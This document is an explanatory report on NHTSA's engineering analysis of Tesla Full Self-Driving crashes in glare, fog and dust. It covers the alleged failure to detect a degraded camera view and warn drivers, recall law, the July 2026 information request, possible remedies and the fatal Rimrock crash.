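# NHTSA's Engineering Analysis of Tesla Full Self-Driving in Poor Visibility

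## Tesla's driver-assistance system and the federal investigation

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that Tesla sells as an option for its electric cars. It steers, brakes, changes speed and follows a route to a destination, on city streets as well as highways, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to a second, deeper stage covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The investigation is limited to whether the software detects when the cameras' view is too poor and alerts the driver in time.

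### What FSD does and what the driver must do

Tesla formerly called the product FSD Beta, and both Tesla and NHTSA also call it Autosteer on City Streets. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S owner's manual, describes how cameras on all four sides of the car feed an on-board computer, where neural networks build a model of the surroundings. The software uses this model to work out where the car should go. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA memo that opened the current stage of the case, describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras; Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021. According to Krisher's Associated Press report *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024), nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

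SAE International, a standards body, publishes a scale that grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. FSD is at Level 2, or partial automation, which means the system controls steering and speed together while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla classifies FSD this way, according to an NHTSA memo on the *2026 Tesla Model 3* page of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. The law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver even when that person isn't touching the controls.

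Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, another chapter of the manual, states that the software does not make the car autonomous and that the driver must be fully attentive and ready to act at once. It also warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance". Tesla and NHTSA therefore agree that bad visibility impairs the system. However, drivers cannot tell from a general warning in a manual when the cameras have just lost the view.

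Tesla has been less cautious elsewhere. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to the company, lists fifteen public statements about FSD, most of them posts on X. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD's struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system has.

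Autopilot is a simpler Tesla product, which Krisher called a fancy version of cruise control. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. FSD is meant to handle whole journeys, including city streets, where it has to watch for things like street signs, as InsideEVs explained in *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for separate monthly mileage for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, among other modes. An Autopilot crash rate or recall is therefore not necessarily evidence about FSD.

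FSD is a Level 2 system, so a Tesla running it is not a driverless car. In August 2026, TechSpot contrasted it with Waymo's robotaxis, which operate at Level 4, without human drivers, inside areas that Waymo has mapped. When conditions exceed what the system can handle, a Level 4 system has to bring the car to safety by itself, while a Level 2 system may leave that to the human, which is why the timing of an alert matters so much for FSD. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, but NHTSA does not list it among the vehicles in the visibility case.

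### How NHTSA investigates a suspected defect

NHTSA writes vehicle safety standards and can require manufacturers to recall vehicles that don't meet a standard or have a safety defect. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale, so much of its work starts only after a fault appears on the road. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles this work. ODI collects complaints and crash reports, looks for patterns in them, investigates possible defects, and oversees recalls.

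Most ODI investigations start as a preliminary evaluation. The office gathers limited information, mainly by sending the manufacturer an information request, a letter of questions that the manufacturer must answer or risk civil penalties. An older set of NHTSA slides lists the possible results as "Recall, Close or Upgrade". An upgrade leads to an engineering analysis, in which ODI examines the suspected fault in technical detail and may use the agency's own test centre. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency tries to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18.

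A recall requires the manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and fix it for free. Manufacturers often fix software defects with an update sent over the internet. Krisher reported that Tesla had recalled FSD twice by October 2024, once because the software rolled through stop signs at low speed and once because it broke other traffic laws. Tesla was to fix both problems with online updates.

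### From four crash reports to an engineering analysis

The visibility case began with four crash reports that Tesla filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use. The reports described cars that crashed with FSD engaged after entering glare, fog or dust. A pedestrian died in one of the crashes. On 17 October 2024 ODI opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, with a short memo, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It wanted to find out how well FSD detected and responded to such conditions, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had changed in the software that might affect its performance.

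ODI sent Tesla its questions on 5 November 2024. Tesla sent an initial response on 18 December, the day the answers were due. With it, Tesla submitted a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), asking the agency to withhold the marked parts from the public. Much of what outsiders know about Tesla's answers comes from NHTSA's descriptions of them.

The preliminary evaluation took 17 months, about twice the agency's target. On 18 March 2026, ODI closed it and opened the engineering analysis, EA26002. By then ODI had identified nine crashes. NHTSA announced the upgrade the next day, according to *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* (Marquette, 2026).

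The number of vehicles rose sharply between the two files, mainly because the later one takes in newer cars:

| | PE24031, opened 17 October 2024 | EA26002, opened 18 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model S and Model X | model years 2016–2024 | model years 2016–2026 |
| Model 3 | 2017–2024 | 2017–2026 |
| Model Y | 2020–2024 | 2020–2026 |
| Cybertruck | 2023–2024 | 2023–2026 |
| Estimated vehicles with FSD | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |

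The models and first model years are the same, but the last model year has moved from 2024 to 2026, and the estimate has grown by 793,752 vehicles, or about a third. Some of the growth may come from older cars. In its letters to Tesla, NHTSA counts every car in which FSD has ever been active in the United States, so a 2019 Model 3 whose owner first subscribed in 2025 would be newly counted. The agency did not break down the increase in its memos. Its estimate for a separate investigation, which it opened in October 2025 over traffic violations by cars using FSD, falls between the two at 2,882,566 vehicles.

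Both the old total and the larger one estimate how many cars have the software, not how many have malfunctioned. ODI did not raise the figure because it found the problem to be more widespread than it had thought. The memo that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), kept the old total and the old model years.

Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the upgrade, according to the Reuters story published by KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, and no later public reply is known. On the day of the announcement, Tesla posted about FSD only to invite people to book a demonstration drive (Transport Topics, 2026). The company maintains, as it had said many times before the case began, that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene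 at all times. It has been more forthcoming with investigators, and reviewed individual crashes with ODI during the preliminary evaluation.

### The alleged defect

FSD includes software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and to alert the driver. NHTSA calls it the degradation detection system. The alleged defect is that in reduced visibility this software fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

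In its letters to Tesla, NHTSA defined "reduced visibility" narrowly, as circumstances that the car cannot clear, such as airborne particles or light sources, and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because the car has wipers and headlights to deal with them. A bright light may also fall outside it if the camera can compensate by adjusting its exposure. That leaves fog, dust, similar conditions, and glare too strong for the camera to correct.

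The allegation has two parts, that FSD fails to detect when its cameras lose visibility and that it fails to warn the driver in time. For example, a low sun might wash out the image from the forward cameras while a Tesla running FSD is heading west at 70 miles an hour. If the software does not register the loss, detection has failed. The driver gets no alert and, because they may still see the road well through sunglasses, has no reason to suspect a problem with the cameras. If the software does register the loss but alerts the driver only one second before the car reaches a stopped vehicle, detection has worked, if late, but the warning has still failed, because the car covers about 100 feet in that second.

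NHTSA wrote that in the crashes ODI had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Software that misses glare needs better detection, but if it detects glare and alerts too late or too faintly, it may need a lower threshold or a stronger signal. To tell these cases apart, the agency asked Tesla in July 2026 how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction to the view after it first appears, how long it then takes to issue any alert, and how long after the alert it disengages.

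NHTSA first described the problem, in October 2024, as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. A few weeks later, its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately". An appropriate reaction could include slowing down or steering around something, so under that wording the agency was questioning how FSD drives in fog. Michael Brooks, the director of the Center for Auto Safety, understood it that way at the time. He told Krisher that NHTSA had earlier held the driver responsible and was now asking whether the system could detect hazards at all, whether or not the driver was attentive.

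The March 2026 wording again takes the driver into account. Read literally, it would not cover a car that drives poorly in fog but gives its driver ample notice. It fits a concern NHTSA has held since its first letter, that people using FSD may not realise when the system has reached its limits. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions were inhibiting FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene.

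NHTSA has not found that FSD has a defect. In both memos of 18 March 2026, it wrote that the available incident data "raise concerns". Some press coverage went further. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the agency "found" that the system fails to warn drivers. That wording has some basis, since ODI did state as fact what had happened in the crashes it reviewed, but it reviewed only a handful, and a defect in 3.2 million vehicles is a much broader claim. The agency also extended its concern to an updated version of the detection software, while acknowledging that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. One purpose of the engineering analysis is to find out. Marquette reported that if NHTSA concludes there is a safety defect and Tesla declines to recall the cars, a panel would consider whether the agency needs to force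 a recall.

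## What NHTSA must establish before a recall, and how far the case has got

US car makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA checks them against the federal safety standards only after they go on sale, by buying some from dealers and testing them. In 2016 NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation, raised the idea of approving automated vehicles before deployment. The law firm Dykema called this a potential deviation from self-certification in *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016). Tesla still needs no federal permission to release or update FSD.

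NHTSA has to prove that FSD has a defect, and the law prescribes no test procedure or minimum number of crashes for doing so. The agency has not alleged that FSD violates a safety standard. It can usually prove that kind of violation with the test specified in the standard.

### From an engineering analysis to a court order

In an engineering analysis, ODI can inspect and test vehicles, run surveys and demand more documents. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits NHTSA, describes how a case can end. If ODI decides that the problem does not merit a recall, it closes the case. It may also close the case at any point if the manufacturer takes action that ODI considers suitable, such as a recall or a customer service campaign. If ODI concludes that there is a defect and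 the manufacturer refuses to act, ODI may present the evidence to a multidisciplinary review panel. If the panel agrees, ODI sends the manufacturer a recall request letter.

The manufacturer can still refuse, because the letter is only a request. To compel a recall, NHTSA has to use section 30118 of Title 49 of the US Code. The agency first makes an initial decision that the vehicles contain a safety defect. It must then immediately notify the manufacturer, hand over the information behind the decision and publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The manufacturer and other interested parties must have a chance to respond, in writing or at a public meeting, before NHTSA can make a final decision and order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect.

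If the manufacturer defies the order, the government can sue in federal court, where it has to prove the defect. NHTSA can order the manufacturer to send owners a provisional notice while the lawsuit is pending. General Motors fought several such cases in the 1970s and 1980s, and the judgments still shape what counts as a defect.

An early recall order also concerned visibility. NHTSA (1976) announced a final determination that the windscreen wipers on certain Mercury Capris were defective, after reports of sudden failures that threw the wiper arm and blade off the car. It directed Ford to recall an estimated 185,000 vehicles.

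The Tesla case is still far from that point. NHTSA has not announced an initial decision on FSD's handling of poor visibility, and no recall request letter is publicly known.

### Recalls without an order

Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. In its annual report on recalls, NHTSA (2026) classes 874 of the 997 recalls in 2025, or 88 percent, as ones it did not influence. From 2005 to 2025 the share was 86 percent. Even a recall that NHTSA influences need not involve an order, since a manufacturer may agree to a recall after talks with the agency or during an investigation.

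The 123 recalls that NHTSA influenced in 2025 covered 15.8 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, about half of all those recalled that year, so counting recalls understates the agency's role. Its pressure matters most in large recalls, and a recall of every car with FSD would be among the largest of recent years.

A recall does not require an engineering analysis, though readers could easily think so from press reports on the Tesla case, which often present the analysis as the step that leads to a recall. Electrek (2026) called it the last investigative step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, which is a fair account of ODI's procedure. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes it as "often the final step before issuing a recall".

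A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect has to report it and recall the vehicles whether or not anyone is investigating. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* lists 1,008 new recalls in the four quarters to March 2026, compared with 38 new investigations of all kinds. The Inspector General found that ODI opened an average of only four engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021. *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats*, a 2019 analysis by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, counted about four preliminary evaluations for every engineering analysis. It explained that the other evaluations end when the manufacturer agrees to a recall or ODI finds too little to pursue.

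The claim is closer to the truth for recalls that NHTSA forces on a manufacturer. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) said that the agency must conduct a defect investigation before it can seek to compel a recall. In practice NHTSA does investigate first, but section 30118 does not mention engineering analyses, and it allows the agency to reach an initial decision through testing, inspection, investigation, research "or otherwise". Sophie Shulman, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, said in response to the Inspector General's 2023 audit that the agency does not wait until an investigation closes to hold a manufacturer accountable. Tesla could therefore recall FSD at any time, and NHTSA could also close the case without a recall.

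### The legal test for a defect

The legal definition of a defect covers performance as well as construction, components and materials, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987). Software can therefore be defective even if no part of the car has broken. The defect must also relate to safety, meaning it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash.

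The leading case on how many failures amount to a defect is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called *Wheels*. In it, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered truck wheels that had broken. General Motors blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that a vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation. It counted failures caused by owner misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, but not normal deterioration from age and wear. Whether a number is significant depends on the circumstances, including how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safe driving.

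In its 1987 opinion, the district court explained that a "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, and need not be a substantial percentage of the vehicles. Once the government has shown a significant number of failures resulting from the defect, the court presumes that the whole class of vehicles is defective, and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption.

In 1977, General Motors also argued that a carburettor defect that could cause engine fires did not pose an unreasonable risk. The D.C. Circuit took what it called a "commonsense" approach to the word "unreasonable" and ruled against the company.

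The government lost a later case, *United States v. General Motors* (1988), over brakes that allegedly locked too early and made General Motors' compact X-cars skid. The D.C. Circuit distinguished it from the earlier disputes, in which broken wheels and failed steering parts were themselves signs of a defect. The X-car case rested on "circumstantial evidence of performance failure". A car can skid for many reasons, including a wet road or a driver's mistake, so a record of skids does not by itself prove the brakes were at fault.

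NHTSA (2016) applied these principles to software and driver assistance in an enforcement guidance bulletin. It said that once engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if the software has not yet failed on the road. It also said, on foreseeable misuse, that a system that lets drivers hand over the main driving tasks may pose an unreasonable risk if its design does not adequately account for a distracted driver who fails to retake control in time. On this view, Tesla cannot answer the allegation just by pointing to a manual that tells drivers to pay attention. However, the bulletin sets out the agency's views on its own powers, and a court could disagree.

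### Nine crashes in 3.2 million vehicles

ODI's nine crashes amount to about one for every 356,000 vehicles in the investigation. The test in *Wheels* is not based on percentages. If it were, a rate this low would probably end the case. NHTSA would argue that nine crashes is more than a trivial number given what the software is for. A system that exists only to warn drivers when the cameras are blinded does not serve its purpose if it gives no warning, and one of these crashes killed a pedestrian.

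The number of vehicles is also a poor measure of how often the software had a chance to fail, because a Tesla that never meets thick fog or a low sun with FSD engaged provides no evidence about the detection software. When the software fails to detect a blinded camera, there may be nothing in the road to hit, or the driver may take over, so crashes are only a fraction of these misses. The proper comparison is between the misses and all the times the cameras lost their view, but neither figure is public.

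There may also be more than nine crashes. NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. Cars with the same hardware and software version share the same detection code, so if ODI traces a crash to a fault in that code, it can argue that all of those cars have the defect.

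Tesla has not argued its side in public, but the X-car decision gives it a serious argument. Unlike a broken wheel, a crash in fog does not by itself show a defect, because people also crash in fog when they drive without assistance, and a driver using FSD is supposed to be watching the road. To treat all nine crashes as software failures, the government would have to show that a timely alert was possible in each one and that its absence contributed to the crash. Tesla could add that its cars do not all run the same software, and that a fault in an old version need not exist in the current one. By Tesla's own analysis, an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. This helps Tesla if the update has since reached the cars, but the update might not have changed the other six crashes.

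NHTSA sometimes closes cases because the harm looks small. In April 2026 it closed a case on Tesla's remote parking feature because incidents were few and none were severe, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). In July it closed another, on unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). ODI weighs both the severity and the frequency of a problem, so a fatal crash makes the visibility case harder to dismiss on those grounds.

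The small number of crashes is therefore probably not Tesla's best defence, and the case is more likely to depend on causation. On that question NHTSA may be better placed than the government was with the X-cars, because a car from 1980 kept no record of what its brakes did in a skid. If a Tesla's logs and video show that the camera images went white eight seconds before impact and that the first alert came one second before, they are fairly direct evidence of the alleged failure. ODI has examined some of this material with Tesla, and in July 2026 it demanded much more.

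### The information request of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 ODI sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests and gave it until 12 August to answer. The letter requested basic information, such as a list of every car in the investigation and its hardware version. It also asked how the detection software recognises degraded visibility, how much of the software's training data showed fog, glare or dust, and for counts of its correct detections, misses and false alarms.

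For each crash in reduced visibility, NHTSA asked Tesla for video and data logs, the alerts the driver had received, the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, and the car's speed at impact. It also asked Tesla to assess whether a newer method of processing camera images would have helped. The answers could settle much of the dispute over what caused the crashes.

The letter also covers how people use FSD, which bears directly on foreseeable misuse. ODI asked Tesla to list the misuse it had considered when designing the system and what it had done to prevent it. ODI also asked where drivers may put their hands, what else they may do while FSD is engaged, and how these activities affect their ability to intervene. Other questions concern the marketing statements and "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document.

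ODI comes close to asking for a recall in one part of its eleventh request. For each change to FSD that relates or may relate to the alleged defect, Tesla must state whether it intends to file a safety recall and, if not, give its "technical and/or legal basis for declining". Tesla can update its cars' software without a recall, and many updates are unrelated to safety. But if an update corrects a safety defect, Tesla must still report the defect and notify owners. If Tesla answered that an update improved visibility alerts but did not correct a defect, it would commit itself to a position that ODI could test against the company's engineering records.

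NHTSA warned that a late or incomplete answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The maximum for a connected series of violations is $139,356,994, which a single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach. The penalties are for withholding information, not for having a defect. The government could also ask a court to order Tesla to comply.

Tesla asked for more time on 5 August, the last day on which the letter allowed it to do so. ODI agreed the next day and extended the deadline for eight requests to 23 September, as recorded in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). For most of them, Tesla explained that it needed longer to locate and compile the material. The extension covered many of the most important answers:

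| Request | Subject |
|---|---|
| 3 | The newer method of processing camera images |
| 4 | Material related to "Radar Saves Us" |
| 5 | "Regressions", a term Tesla uses in measuring performance, and tests around the move to cameras alone |
| 9 | Evidence from individual crashes |
| 10 | Tests and studies related to the alleged defect |
| 11 | Changes to the system, and whether Tesla intends to file a recall |
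| 13 | Alerts and other means of keeping drivers ready to intervene |
| 16 | Changes meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking |

The other sixteen answers were still due on 12 August. Their subjects included the training data for the detection software, a 2024 change to the visibility alert, and Tesla's assessment of whether customers understand the system's limits.

The extension memo is the latest known document in the public file, and as of early December 2026 none of Tesla's answers has appeared there. Tesla may still have met its deadlines. NHTSA publishes documents only after removing confidential information, and Tesla sought confidential treatment for its answers in the preliminary evaluation. The agency has also been slow to post files. When the Inspector General checked 13 preliminary evaluations from 2018 and 2019, more than half lacked at least one document that should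 have been on the public website. ODI may also have granted Tesla a further extension. In the separate case on traffic violations by cars using FSD, it granted Tesla more time in March 2026 for a letter originally due in January, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

Under NHTSA's 18-month target for engineering analyses, the visibility case would end in September 2027. The target is not a legal deadline. ODI's earlier target was one year, and the engineering analyses in the Inspector General's 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 1,001 days. At that pace, the case would last until December 2028. ODI staff attributed delays partly to limited resources and partly to correspondence with manufacturers, including requests for extensions. However, the one engineering analysis in the 2021 sample took only 307 days.

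### What a remedy could be

A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must repair it, replace it or offer a refund. For FSD, a repair would most likely start with software. In 2024, Tesla accounted for about 5.1 million of the 6.8 million vehicles in recalls that manufacturers remedied wholly or partly with over-the-air software updates, according to NHTSA's annual report. These figures count a car twice if it was in two recalls.

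The simplest change would be for Tesla to make the alerts louder or harder to miss, or to issue them earlier. ODI has already asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. But if the software does not detect the glare at all, Tesla has to improve the detection, for example by training the software on more images of fog and dust or lowering the threshold at which it reports a degraded view.

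With a lower threshold, the software would catch more cases of blinded cameras but would also raise more false alarms, which drivers might start to ignore. If the car slows down whenever the software detects possible poor visibility, false alarms could also cause needless braking. NHTSA asked Tesla what tradeoffs it had made in updates intended to reduce such events, including any rise in missed detections.

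Tesla could instead restrict when FSD operates. The car might refuse to engage the system in thick fog, slow down as visibility worsens, or hand control back to the driver. In its July letter, NHTSA asked which conditions already make FSD disengage and whether the car brakes, slows or steers beforehand. These limits would work only if the car reliably detected poor visibility, and a sudden handover in fog could be dangerous. Restrictions would also be hard to reconcile with Tesla's claims that FSD works in all conditions.

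New hardware would be the most expensive remedy. NHTSA has not asked Tesla to install any, but it did ask what role cameras and other sensors have played in FSD since 2020, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. Software that reliably detects when a camera image is unusable and warns the driver in time could be enough to fix the alleged defect, even if the cameras still could not see through fog. The case for another sensor would be much stronger if Tesla's data showed that the software often cannot detect from camera images alone that something ahead is no longer visible. Adding a sensor to existing cars would require workshop visits and possibly a redesign of the software, which now relies only on cameras.

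NHTSA can keep investigating after a software recall. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 because its robotaxis could drive past stopped school buses, and reported that every affected vehicle had received the corrected software by 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. An FSD update for poor visibility would be harder to check. Video can show a robotaxi passing a school bus, but a missed alert in glare may leave no trace outside Tesla's own data unless the car crashes.

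## What the crash reports show

The nine crashes in NHTSA's visibility case can show that something goes wrong, and sometimes how, but not how often. Most of the public evidence on them comes from a table of counts and a few sentences in NHTSA's memos. The fatal crash near Rimrock, Arizona, is by far the best documented.

### How NHTSA counts the nine crashes

NHTSA sorts the incidents in a defect case by who reported them. Its two memos of 18 March 2026 contain the same figures:

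| | From Tesla | From Standing General Order or media reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Crashes with an injury | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| People injured | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fatal crashes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 0 | 1 | 1 |

NHTSA listed seven Standing General Order report numbers for the crashes in this table, which matches the seven in the middle column, so it appears that none of those seven is documented by press coverage alone. The two crashes from Tesla have no listed number. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA again listed seven report numbers and said it was giving them "when available".

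Those two crashes may have been too minor for the order to require Tesla to report them. As NHTSA summarised the rules in 2022, a company had to report a crash if a Level 2 system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and at least one of these was also true: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Tesla would not have had to report a crash in which a car scraped a guardrail in fog and was then driven home.

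The tally includes no owner complaints, and NHTSA's list of complaints for the engineering analysis is empty. NHTSA also counted no incidents from the early warning data that manufacturers regularly submit, which include claims of death and injury. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the software works, because a driver who takes over in strong glare may never learn that the software should have issued an alert. The list also covers only complaints that ODI linked to this case, so owners may have complained about FSD in glare without being listed.

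News reports differ on the number of injury crashes. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relayed Electrek's count of one fatal crash and one injury crash. Both counts trace to NHTSA's table, which lists two crashes with an injury but only one injured person.

NHTSA probably counted the fatal crash as an injury crash too, but counted the woman who died only as a death. In that case, two of the nine crashes harmed someone. One killed a pedestrian and the other injured one person. The earlier figures support this reading. In October 2024, NHTSA reported one injury crash in addition to the fatal one. By March 2026, it counted two injury crashes but still only one injured person. NHTSA has not explained the change. It could have added another injury crash without recording how many people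 were hurt, but that is less plausible. Electrek's count is therefore probably right, and Reuters' probably counts the fatal crash twice.

### What the individual reports disclose

Tesla withholds the most useful parts of its crash reports from the public. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla redacts the narrative, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area in virtually all of its reports. Tesla claims these details are confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. In a poor-visibility crash, the narrative might mention glare or an alert, and the software version would help show which detection software the car was running.

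The public can still see the city, state, month, time, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks robotaxi fleets, reproduces some of these records. *Report 13781-10653*, which is not part of the visibility case, concerns a 2026 Model Y that collided with a passenger car on a highway in Las Vegas in April 2025. The Tesla was going straight at 69 miles an hour with driver assistance engaged. The report lists the severity of any injury as unknown and the weather as "Clear", and its narrative is blacked out.

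Glare is often worst in clear weather, so a report that lists the weather as clear does not rule out glare. A database search for rain or fog would miss such crashes. The redacted software version also makes it hard to tell whether a car was running FSD or Autopilot. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably identify further visibility crashes among the nearly 4,000 reports Tesla has filed.

NHTSA's memos identify most of the nine crashes only by report number. The table below omits 13781, the prefix for Tesla's reports, from the start of every number. Some details of the Rimrock crash come from police and press accounts.

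| Crash | In the case since | Date, place and vehicle | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimrock, probably report 8004 | October 2024 | 27 November 2023 local time; Interstate 17, Arizona; 2021 Model Y | Sun glare | Hit a stopped Toyota 4Runner and a pedestrian, who died |
| Reports 7181, 7381 and 7767 | October 2024 | Not given in the memos | Glare, fog or airborne dust | One of the three crashes involved a reported injury |
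| Reports 7964, 8977 and 9267 | March 2026 | Not given in the memos | Reduced visibility, type not specified | No deaths |
| Two crashes without a report number | March 2026 | Not given in the memos | Reduced visibility, type not specified | No injuries or deaths |

NHTSA did not say which number belongs to the fatal crash. It listed 8004 first in October 2024, ahead of three lower numbers, and again in 2026. The simplest explanation is that it listed the most serious crash first.

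The report numbers also indicate roughly when NHTSA received each report, because they seem to run in one sequence across all companies. All seven are lower than the Las Vegas report's number, so Tesla probably filed these reports before the middle of 2025. Report 7964 is numbered below 8004, so NHTSA probably already had that report when it opened the case with four others in October 2024. If so, the agency either did not recognise it as a visibility crash at first or did not consider the evidence strong enough.

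NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents, but has published only their report numbers: 11937, 13211, 13569, 13633, 13693 and 13788. In Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, other crashes with numbers close to the last four happened in December 2025 and January 2026. Tesla therefore probably reported those four in early 2026 and the first two in 2025. The crashes could be older, because Tesla has sometimes reported crashes late.

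These six incidents may be better evidence about current software than the original nine. If FSD also failed to warn drivers in crashes from the winter of 2025–26, it would be harder for Tesla to argue that the problem was limited to old versions. However, NHTSA has not said that visibility played a part in any of the six. Its July 2026 letter still refers to nine crashes, so the agency had not publicly added any of them by then.

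### The fatal crash near Rimrock

The crash took place on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, roughly 100 miles north of Phoenix, shortly after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. The time comes from an Arizona Department of Public Safety statement, which the Associated Press reported in a story on KQED's website. An earlier collision between two vehicles had closed the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two of its occupants got out to direct traffic. The Tesla, a red Model Y, struck the 4Runner and one of the two people directing traffic, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, Arizona, who died at the scene.

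Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* identifies her as Johna Story. It reports that the Tesla was using FSD and hit her at high speed, and that sun glare had caused the earlier collision.

NHTSA and some news reports date the crash to 28 November, probably because of time zones. Lambert explains that Tesla's reports record times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona. Just after five in the afternoon on the 27th in Rimrock was therefore just after midnight on the 28th in Coordinated Universal Time. The local time also fits the accounts of glare, because the sun sets there at about a quarter past five in late November and would have been very low.

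Bloomberg reconstructed the crash in 2025, partly from videos and photographs it obtained through public-records requests. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead, according to the car website Carscoops. This is good evidence that the camera's view was poor, but it does not show what the driver could see, because cameras and human eyes handle bright light differently. Footage of the road also cannot show whether the software had detected the glare or whether an alert had appeared on the driver's screen.

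The police account does not answer these questions either. It gives the order of events but, as the Associated Press reported it, does not mention FSD or assign blame. A trial might have brought out more, but Story's daughter settled her lawsuit against Tesla and the driver, as Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Settles First FSD Pedestrian Fatality Case as NHTSA Expands Probe* (2026) reported in June. The parties did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the software was defective or the driver negligent, and the settlement is not evidence of either. It also does not limit NHTSA, which can still demand the car's data from Tesla.

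Tesla submitted its Standing General Order report on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. The deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the delay alone does not show that Tesla broke the rules. NHTSA has had wider concerns about late reports, and in August 2025 it opened an audit of how promptly Tesla files them (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

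Tesla could point out that people had just crashed in the same glare without FSD, so the Model Y might have crashed whatever its software did. But the driver of the 4Runner had managed to stop, so at least one driver could see the blocked lane, though the 4Runner may have arrived a little earlier, in different light, or been going more slowly.

### What the crashes have in common

In the crashes it reviewed, ODI found that FSD did not detect the poor visibility, alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. ODI did not say how many crashes involved each failure. The software may have missed the glare or fog entirely in eight crashes and given a late alert in one, or the other way round.

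NHTSA also did not define "immediately". In July it asked Tesla how much time passed between the last visibility alert and the impact in each crash, which suggests it did not yet have usable figures for all of them.

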